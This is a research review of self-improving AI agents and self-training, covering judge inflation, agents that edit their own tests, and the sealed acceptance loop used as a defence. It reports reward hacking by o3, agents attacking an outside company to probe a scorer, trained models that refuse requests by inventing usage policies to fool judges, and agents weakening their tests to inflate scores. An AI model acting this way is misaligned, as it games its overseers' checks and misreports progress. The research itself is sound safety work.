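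METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found gaming without a training series designed to encourage it. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR suggested that much of the difference arose because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw when they left their detector visible, although METR's two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. METR counted many kinds of gaming, so its figures are not directly comparable with Denison and colleagues' count of rewritten rewards. After OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer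 worked.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. This is reasonable when the benchmark consists of coding tasks, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers may be no better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes the assumption by putting the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one editable program, so the procedure for deciding what to improve can also change.

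| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow | editable | editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | fixed | editable |
| Language model's weights | fixed | fixed |
| Choice of parents | fixed | fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | fixed | fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming it, whereas in some other systems the evaluator changes with the agent. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the system modify how it chose parent agents, but the results below do not depend on that experiment.

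For some domains, they also divided the tasks more strictly than the original system did. In paper review, where an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, the improver could read results on 100 training papers. Results on a second 100 determined which agents became parents, and a third 100 were used only for the final test. The coding and robotics domains had no separate set for choosing parents, so the improver could read the same results that guided selection.

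On coding, Hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. In paper review, its score on the final test rose from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for a human-written reviewing program. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent's answers got no credit for their content when they were in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions the researchers had adapted by hand to these domains reached 59.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference from Hyperagents. The argument for an editable improver is therefore that it did at least as well without this manual work.

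In the robotics domain, an agent writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agent doesn't control its own score, which is based on a fixed measure of what the robot does after training. During the search, the robots had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible, and it usually produced robots that jumped instead of standing tall. The median score was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the starting agent and 0.348 for a default reward that used the test's measure directly.

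Zhang and colleagues also tested the improver itself by moving improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver and the transferred ones each started from the same basic task agent and had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, during which they could not change themselves. The median gain in accuracy was zero for the original improver and 62 percentage points for the transferred ones. Transferring the evolved task agents without their improvers raised accuracy by only 10 points.

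This is in effect a swap test, and it supports a claim about the improver that the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation could not. But the basic agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 62 points may reflect an improver that was better at noticing and repairing this sort of fault. That skill is useful, but narrower than one might infer from the number.

The evidence that gains build on one another is much weaker. When the system could keep modifying its improver for 200 rounds, it reached 64.0% accuracy in mathematics grading starting from the transferred agents and 61.0% starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up the first improvements without clearly raising the final accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

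Some agents also wrote code to track their own performance and store conclusions for later rounds. One agent noted that a change had made paper review worse because the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers, and it corrected the prompt. Such records may help an agent improve, but they are not independent evidence of progress because the agent controls the code that writes them. Even if an agent recorded a false improvement, the fixed evaluator would still determine its score.

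### A large development gain and smaller gains elsewhere

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the same basic loop but changed the evidence available for each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on one failed attempt. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. A fault that recurs across tasks is more likely to lie in the agent's general procedure, and another agent's successful attempt may show what the failing agent lacks. No agent saw private tests or their results during the search, so this information could not reach the agents as it could through o1's diagnosis in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

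Liu and colleagues gave their system and an earlier one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the same starting agent, language model and number of evaluations. Both searched on 60 Polyglot tasks. The researchers then froze the resulting agents and tested them on samples from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
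|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (development) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (held out) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (held out) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on its development tasks but 10.0 and 13.3 points on the held-out benchmarks. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues report that the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks confirms the result, so the agent did not merely learn the 60 it had practised on. The held-out benchmarks pose a different kind of problem, and a better procedure for short exercises may help less in a large codebase.

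The held-out gains are uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark, which would mean the agent solved six more tasks on one and eight more on the other. If the scores are treated as independent samples, each gain is only about one and a half standard errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches and that the models' training data may have included public benchmark material.

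The Huxley-Gödel Machine's result is a clearer reason not to rely on the development score. Its agent gained 27.1 points on the Polyglot tasks, yet it scored 3.4 points lower than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and only 1.6 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. The agent could neither edit nor read the development tests, but its large gain on them was still a poor guide to how it would do on other software tasks.

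## Updating weights on executed results or on the model's own judgement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites the code around it while its own weights stay fixed. Training a model on its own output, by contrast, changes its weights. The model produces several answers, each answer receives a reward, and training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a program that runs the answer or from a language model that judges it. Chen and colleagues found that a model's judgement guided at least some of the changes in 34 of 90 self-improvement studies. In 20 of those, the system being improved was also the judge.

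### Absolute Zero: the model sets the puzzles and Python marks them

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding puzzles that the models had invented. To make a puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of input-output examples.

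Python checks also determine which puzzles are valid. Each puzzle's program must run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages, and return the same output twice. Two runs can miss a program whose output varies only occasionally, so a few puzzles could have unreliable answers.

A correct solution scores 1, a wrong one scores -0.5, and an unreadable one scores -1. If the task is to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. If the task is to write a program, the model sees only half of the examples and its program must also fit the hidden half, so a program that just lists the visible examples will fail.

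The model also earns a reward for inventing useful puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for having proposed that puzzle is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore scores 0.875, and one it never solves scores 0. This favours puzzles that the model can only just solve.

The model chooses the puzzles it practises on, and it has some influence over the reward for proposing them, since that depends on its own success rate. It doesn't control what a program returns when Python runs it, so persuasive reasoning cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer. But a rising reward would still be poor evidence of improvement, because the model's choice of puzzles changes from round to round. It could become very good at a narrow kind of puzzle without gaining any skill that is useful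 elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
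| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Every average rose, and the Qwen models' mathematics scores rose most, although all the training used coding puzzles. The 7B coding model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. In mathematics alone, some models trained on curated data scored higher, up to 45.8.

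Part of the gain may be ability that the starting models had but did not show. Training raised the overall average of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8, and the developer's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. But not all further training does as well. Two models trained from the same 7B coding model on 22,000 curated coding problems reached only 42.4 and 44.3.

Letting the model choose its puzzles seems to have contributed less than rewarding it for solutions checked by execution. In a test on a single 7B model, the overall average fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues stopped training the model to propose puzzles and only prompted it for them.

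The executed reward depends only on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning that comes before them. After training, the Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, in one case stating that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few examples cannot show that the training caused this, but nothing in the reward would have discouraged it.

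### Models that judge their own answers

Most requests to a language model have no answer that Python can check. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model supply the reward instead. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written examples of answering requests and judging answers. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new request and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the weights to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

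GPT-4 rated the model's responses above those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time after the initial training and 20.4% of the time two rounds later. The model's own judgements agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Its mathematics improved little, and its average response more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues did not establish whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes such methods as weak in mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution separately.

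In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also compares pairs of its own judgements, and training makes the ones it chooses more likely. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% when the model was trained without comparing judgements. But the judge's scores became inflated. When two judgements gave different scores, the model chose the higher one 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. The average score for the original model's responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five. Those responses had not improved, so the rise was entirely criterion drift. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved only temporarily.

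### A judge that approves more wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on its own judgements of its answers to problems with known solutions. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. To audit the model, a separate program checked its final answers to 1,319 other questions against correct answers hidden from both the model and the judge.

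Over three runs with different random seeds, the judge's average pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while actual accuracy fell slightly from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge's verdicts alone would have suggested that the model now solved almost every problem.

The change in the pass rate has a simple explanation. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *T* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

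pass rate = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

Before training, this was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Accuracy and *T* hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from *F*, which rose to 0.906 in the run that Zhou analysed most closely. In that run, the chance that an accepted answer was right fell during training from about 28% to 21%, barely higher than the chance for an answer picked at random.

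Training raises *F* because the wrong answers it reinforces are those the judge accepts, and these become more common in the model's output. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, and the judge accepts a tidy one and rejects a muddled one. DPO then makes the tidy wrong answer more likely. At 21% accuracy, all four answers would be wrong on at least 39% of questions, and on more if the right answers were concentrated on easy questions.

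Training made the model's wrong answers more likely to pass, even with an unchanged judge. The model and the judge started with the same weights, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To check whether this explained the result, Zhou had the original judge, with its weights frozen, assess answers from before and after training. On 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, and were cleanly written but contained arithmetic mistakes.

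Judges that had played no part in the training accepted more of the wrong answers too. These are the results for the run analysed most closely:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

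Requiring three judges to agree helped less than one would hope, because they tended to accept the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how such shared errors distort an audit. When all three judges were used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

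Zhou also ran the same training with a program that rewarded only correct final answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy then stayed about the same during training, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not DPO itself. But accuracy rose by only three points even with the correct reward, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is partly a result of the setup.

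The setup was deliberately hard: the model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to select from. If the true accuracy is *a*, the judge's pass rate can exceed it by at most 1 − *a*, so the maximum gap shrinks as the model improves. When the model could reason at length, it started with about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the model produced far fewer of them.

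Inflation also does not happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose from 65% to 81–86% in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy was essentially unchanged in all five.

A similar effect appeared without any training when a model chose the best of several programs it had written. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one solution per problem, the pass rate according to its own judgement was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate, measured by hidden tests. When it chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

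### Making the judge solve the problem first

The same Qwen3-4B model that accepted most of the wrong answers could solve 93% of the problems itself. Zhou therefore made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on the 128-question set. When the judge was instead told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 72%, because it did not have to commit to an answer of its own.

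Zhou attributes the difference to independence. A judge that solves the problem separately can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Extra computation may also have helped, at least in the Gemma runs, where the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and the ordinary judge only 256. The experiment shows that the combination works, but not how much of the benefit comes from independence alone.

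The method also requires a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, writing a solution first reduced an 8B judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points, but it increased the 1.7B judge's overestimate from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. When the stricter check was used as a training reward on the mathematics questions, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

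### Tasks with no answer to execute

One argument for judged rewards is that people want models to write clear letters, give useful advice and tell good stories, and no program can check whether they have done these things well. Comparing final answers, as Zhou's stricter judge does, doesn't help with these tasks either. A developer who used only executed rewards would have to leave these abilities out of training or hope that they improve as a side effect. Absolute Zero gives some support for that hope, since practice on code improved mathematics, but mathematics, like code, has definite answers.

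In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring give a better reward. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. The small judges then supplied the reward for training other models, and gpt-oss-120b assessed those models.

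With judges that gave a score immediately, the training reward kept rising while the large model's scores eventually fell. With judges that reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too, which seemed to provide the outside confirmation that judged rewards need. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the trained models had learned the trick of refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

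The trick also worked on a judge that had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred responses from a trained Llama-3.1-8B to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the small model above several much stronger ones. A different and more capable judge is therefore not a sufficient outside check if the same trick works on it. Reading a sample of the responses was enough to expose this trick.

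Zhou's results suggest that a judged reward is safest when the model is already right most of the time, or when the judge can solve the task independently and compare answers. These conditions limit how far the score can mislead, but neither Zhou nor Liu and colleagues found a judged reward that produced a clear gain on an outside test. Older work by Yuan and colleagues gives better evidence of a gain. The researchers themselves compared responses to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and increasingly favoured the later versions. The test was small, and they may have liked the longer responses for their length. Still, it shows that judged rewards can produce responses that people prefer, at least over a few rounds.

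The improvement in that model's agreement with human rankings is weaker evidence. People had ranked an existing set of responses, so the test does not show how well the model judges responses that have been trained to score well with it. Zhou's frozen judge assessed right answers well but had problems because training changed which wrong answers it was given.

Outside checks by people are still rare on open-ended tasks, where they would be most useful. The review by Chen and colleagues includes 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks. One relied on human raters alone for its audit, four on a model judge alone, and fifteen on a mixture of graders. The other five had no audit beyond the tasks used in development.

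### Checking a model before and after an update

Outside checks matter more for weight updates because reviewers have little else to go on. A reviewer can read a prompt edit, delete one sentence of it and run the agent again. Anyone who read the code of the agent that stopped writing its detector's markers could see what had changed. If training had produced the same habit, the change would have been spread across a very large number of weights, with no single weight representing the habit. One step of Absolute Zero's training draws on 384 responses, and its effect mixes with those of all earlier steps. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but usually cannot remove one unwanted habit and keep the rest of what the model learned.

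Researchers can still use ablations and similar controls to find out which part of a training procedure caused an effect. Zhou used them to trace the inflated pass rate to the judged reward, and when Zhao and colleagues removed the program-writing puzzles, the overall average fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Such experiments show what a procedure tends to do, but results can vary between runs. The same procedure inflated the judge's pass rate in three of Zhou's Gemma runs and not in the other two, so someone has to test the particular weights that will be used.

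As with any persistent change, the audit compares the old and new versions on held-out tasks, here with the same grader, prompts and compute limits. A difference larger than chance would explain is good evidence that the update changed performance on tasks of that kind. An average can hide losses, so it helps to look at each task and benchmark separately. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's average coding score by 3.2 points, but the model's score on one of the three coding benchmarks fell from 73.2 to 71.3.

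The tasks should also cover behaviour that the training was not meant to change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) ran safety benchmarks on Absolute Zero models of two sizes and on the Qwen models they were trained from. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reports that training on self-generated data can make agents carry out harmful instructions they previously refused. A coding or mathematics benchmark would not reveal such a change.

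Agents can also become easier to attack without weight updates. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that stored records of past tasks for later use. For every model tested, attacks succeeded more often after the agents had accumulated these records, even though the tasks were harmless. A developer can at least read the records and delete some to see which ones make attacks more likely to succeed.

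A before-and-after comparison covers only the behaviour it samples. Zhou's stricter judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. If a fault is rarer, or appears only in situations nobody thought to include, both versions could pass every test. A developer who keeps the old weights can compare the two versions again when someone discovers a new way for them to fail.

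## Agents that write their own tests: the sealed acceptance experiment

Coding agents routinely write tests for their own programs, and an agent that works on a program for a long time may be the only one maintaining its tests. If the second half of the claim is right, a high score on such tests is poor evidence of improvement, because the agent can change the tests along with the program. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They had language models rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests, while a hidden evaluation measured how well the program played.

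### Learning a game by editing code

The setting comes from Weng's blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), where Weng called it heuristic learning. Weng asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write rules for playing Atari video games. Codex edited a program, ran it, studied the logs and replays, and edited it again, without training a neural network.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Codex's program improved from 387 points to 507, then 839, and finally 864, the highest possible score. At 387 points, it rarely missed the ball but kept sending it along the same path, where it hit no new bricks. Codex fixed this by making the program vary the ball's path whenever the score stopped rising. Codex could see the score but could not change how the game counted points. Weng warned that if a test is too narrow, the program may learn to exploit it.

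Guo and colleagues studied what happens when the agent's own tests supply the feedback. Each run began with a weak program, called the policy, and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the policy, the tests and their results, and then submitted a new policy and new tests. The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests that passed.

After the last round, the researchers ran the final policy on five hidden random seeds, with six full games on each, and averaged the points. The agent never saw these games or their results, which served only as an audit.

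The hidden games also behaved differently from those available to the agent. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This exposes policies that only replay a memorised sequence. One of Weng's programs scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge by running through 86 fixed manoeuvres, and a few repeated actions would probably have made it fail.

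### Good marks and poor play

The verifier-deployment gap is the difference between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance on a hidden evaluation. To measure it, Guo and colleagues first ran seven models on five games without any protection against bad changes. The table gives the average points in the hidden games, with the final self-score in brackets.

| Player | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Pong | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
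|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 307.3 | −20.7 | 68.4 | 148.0 |
| Human | 30.5 | 6,951.6 | 14.6 | 42,054.7 | 1,668.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 (0.94) | 203.7 (0.97) | −21.0 (0.91) | 110.0 (0.71) | 310.0 (0.96) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 (0.91) | 1,572.3 (0.81) | −16.2 (0.90) | 71.3 (0.70) | 282.3 (0.86) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 (0.77) | 364.4 (0.88) | −21.0 (0.83) | 0.0 (0.75) | 136.8 (0.92) |
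| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 (1.00) | 345.3 (0.92) | −21.0 (0.96) | 80.0 (1.00) | 69.8 (0.92) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 (0.92) | 180.0 (0.93) | −21.0 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.96) | 0.0 (0.95) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 (1.00) | 550.3 (1.00) | −21.0 (0.96) | 100.0 (1.00) | 270.0 (0.96) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 879.0 (1.00) | −21.0 (1.00) | 0.0 (1.00) | 271.8 (1.00) |

GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in all five games, but its Breakout policy earned 7.4 points and its Seaquest policy earned none. Every model's self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 policies scored below random play, and none matched the human score. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where random play scores barely above −21.0, the score for losing every point. The other nine are clearer failures.

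The two kinds of score use different units, so a self-score of 1.00 does not correspond to any particular number of points. A mediocre player could pass a reasonable test, such as one that checks whether the paddle moves towards the ball. It matters more whether the self-score falls when the policy gets worse. In one DeepSeek run, the policy reached 17.6 points in the hidden Breakout games, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Its test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the tests gave almost no sign that an edit had cut the policy's score by more than half.

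Some of the gap in the table may come from unfamiliar conditions rather than bad tests. An agent cannot write tests for conditions it does not know about, and a policy might play the ordinary game well but fail when actions stick. Comparing versions within the DeepSeek run also avoids this problem. All versions faced the same hidden conditions, so the conditions cannot explain why one version did worse than another.

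Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never discover a good policy from those that discover one and later overwrite it. An agent can fail in either way without cheating. It can raise its self-score by testing easier situations, lowering the threshold for a pass, or concentrating on a few special cases, and each change can look like ordinary maintenance. The tests can also share the policy's mistakes. An agent that misunderstands how the ball bounces may write that error into both the paddle's movements and the positions its tests expect.

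### How the sealed acceptance loop works

Guo and colleagues' remedy is a sealed acceptance loop. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but a new policy must pass a separate check before it replaces the current one. The harness, the program that runs the experiment, makes both policies play the same set of hidden games, which differ from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation. Guo and colleagues call this check an audit, but "hidden check" is clearer because its results determine which changes the agent keeps.

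Let *b* be the current policy's average score on the hidden check and *c* the candidate's. The harness accepts the candidate if

*c* ≥ *b* − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|*b*|).

Here δ is the slack, either a fixed share ρ of the current score or a minimum amount δ_min, whichever is larger. If the current policy scores 14 and the slack is 10%, the harness accepts any candidate that scores at least 12.6. If the candidate scores less, the harness keeps the current policy and its tests, so a rejected round cannot leave weaker tests behind. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected its candidate.

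Each part of this design prevents a different failure:

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The harness chooses the games and their conditions | The agent could choose easy ones |
| The agent cannot see the games, their conditions or the scores | The agent could adapt its policy to them |
| The agent receives only "accept" or "reject" | The score could become a new target |
| The harness keeps the current version after a clear regression | Later rounds would build on the damage |

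Even these verdicts leak a little information, and a hidden check can wear out if a long-running loop keeps reusing it.

The slack prevents random variation in the scores from blocking harmless changes, but it also lets small losses accumulate, because the harness compares each candidate with the current version, not with the best version so far. At a slack of 10%, ten candidates in a row that each lost the full 10% would take the score from 14 to 4.9 without any being rejected. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would stop losses from accumulating this way.

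### Six ways to accept a change

On Breakout, Guo and colleagues compared six experimental conditions. The first had no protection. The next two put rules on the agent's tests. One rule barred the agent from visibly weakening them, and the other required the candidate to beat a trivial policy. The fourth used the agent's own tests as a gate and restored the previous policy and tests after a rejection. The last two were the sealed loop and a version of it that revealed the hidden check's scores.

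The table gives average points over three random seeds in the final evaluation. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | No weaker tests | Beat a trivial policy | Gate on own tests | Sealed loop | Sealed loop, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
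| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

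The two rules on test-writing did not help, and each gave a lower score than no protection for four of the six models. Neither rule compares the candidate with the policy it would replace. An agent can obey a ban on weaker tests by adding strict tests of situations that seldom arise in play, and a policy that has lost half its ability may still beat a trivial one.

The sealed loop had a higher average than no protection for all six models. If sealing made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times, so the overall result is fairly convincing. The evidence for individual models is much weaker. Gemini is the only model whose reported figures establish that every sealed run beat every unprotected one.

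GPT-5.5 averaged 15.2 points with the sealed loop and 7.2 with the gate on its own tests. The averages and ranges imply that its worst sealed run scored between about 5 and 10 points, so that run may have done worse than the runs with the other gate. MiniMax's averages of 13.5 and 12.8 are practically the same, given how widely the runs varied.

The evidence that secrecy matters is mixed too. Revealing the scores made no difference for DeepSeek and lowered the average for the other five models. Doubao accounts for about three-fifths of the total loss, and its three sealed runs spanned 52 points. Without Doubao, the version with revealed scores keeps about three-quarters of the sealed loop's gain over no protection. However, the agents had only ten rounds to exploit what they saw, and secrecy could matter more in a longer run.

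### How much rollback contributes

The sealed loop combines an outside check with rollback, which restores the previous version. It could also appear to work only because the agent had more chances to find a good policy, since the main Breakout experiment did not give every arm the same number of candidates. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot that did. The figures in brackets are the points the policy lost between its best round and its last.

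| Model | No protection | Gate on own tests | Sealed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (5.8) | 16.4 (0.0) | 16.2 (1.4) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (10.0) | 17.6 (0.1) | 20.8 (0.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (2.3) | 1.6 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (9.5) | 19.9 (0.6) | 22.0 (0.0) |
| Average | 7.7 (6.9) | 13.9 (0.5) | 15.4 (0.4) |

All three arms had similar peaks, averaging 14 to 16 points. The unprotected agents found good policies about as often as the protected ones but then overwrote them, so extra search does not explain the benefit.

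The gate on the agent's own tests came closer to the sealed loop in the pilot than in the main experiment. In the pilot, it achieved about four-fifths of the sealed loop's gain and did slightly better than the sealed loop for DeepSeek. In the main experiment, it averaged 9.6 points for the five models that completed it, no better than the same models without protection. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with this gate in the main experiment and 19.9 in the pilot. The hidden check itself could therefore contribute anywhere from about 1.5 points (the difference between the two gates in the pilot) to about 12 (the difference in the main experiment).

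Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. Their results support the view that such a signal helps, but they don't show that an agent's own tests are useless. When the harness restores an earlier set of tests along with the policy, those tests may still catch some later mistakes.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) helps explain why rollback works. Wang and Qi changed the prompts of simulated airline customer-service agents and then tried to undo the changes. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, within normal variation between runs. When the system had to work out how to undo a change without a saved copy, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before the change was 16 percentage points lower than that variation alone would produce. The sealed loop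 always keeps a copy, so it does not depend on the agent to repair its own mistake.

Rollback cannot undo what an agent has already done, which matters more outside games. In Wang and Qi's experiment, three accepted changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live. The sealed loop tests a candidate before deployment, which avoids this harm if the check catches the fault.

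Wang and Qi also found that the quality of the check matters less when the candidates perform similarly. They compared eight prompt changes and randomly reversed the verdicts of a reliable program. Even verdicts no better than coin tosses reduced the success rate by only 6.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with 20 test tasks. The best candidate was only 6.9 points better than the average one, so a bad choice did little harm. In Breakout, one edit could halve the score, so the choice mattered much more.

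### Where the sealed loop fails

The sealed loop can only preserve a good policy after the agent has found one. In the pilot, it rejected eight of MiniMax's candidates, and the final policy still scored only 2.5 points.

The hidden check can also rank two policies in the wrong order. In a longer DeepSeek run, the harness accepted two early versions and rejected all 19 that followed. The rejected candidates scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the hidden check, well below the current policy, so most rejections were probably right. But the second accepted version had raised the hidden check score from 12.7 to 14.2 while lowering the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. Nobody had altered the check, but it covered a limited number of games, and the result in those games did not match the result elsewhere.

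Accepting that version had a lasting downside, because it became the standard for all later candidates. If the slack was small, the harness could have rejected a policy that scored 13 on the hidden check, even if that policy would have played better in the final evaluation. More games in the hidden check would reduce random errors of this kind, but they would not help if all the games had conditions unlike those in the final evaluation.

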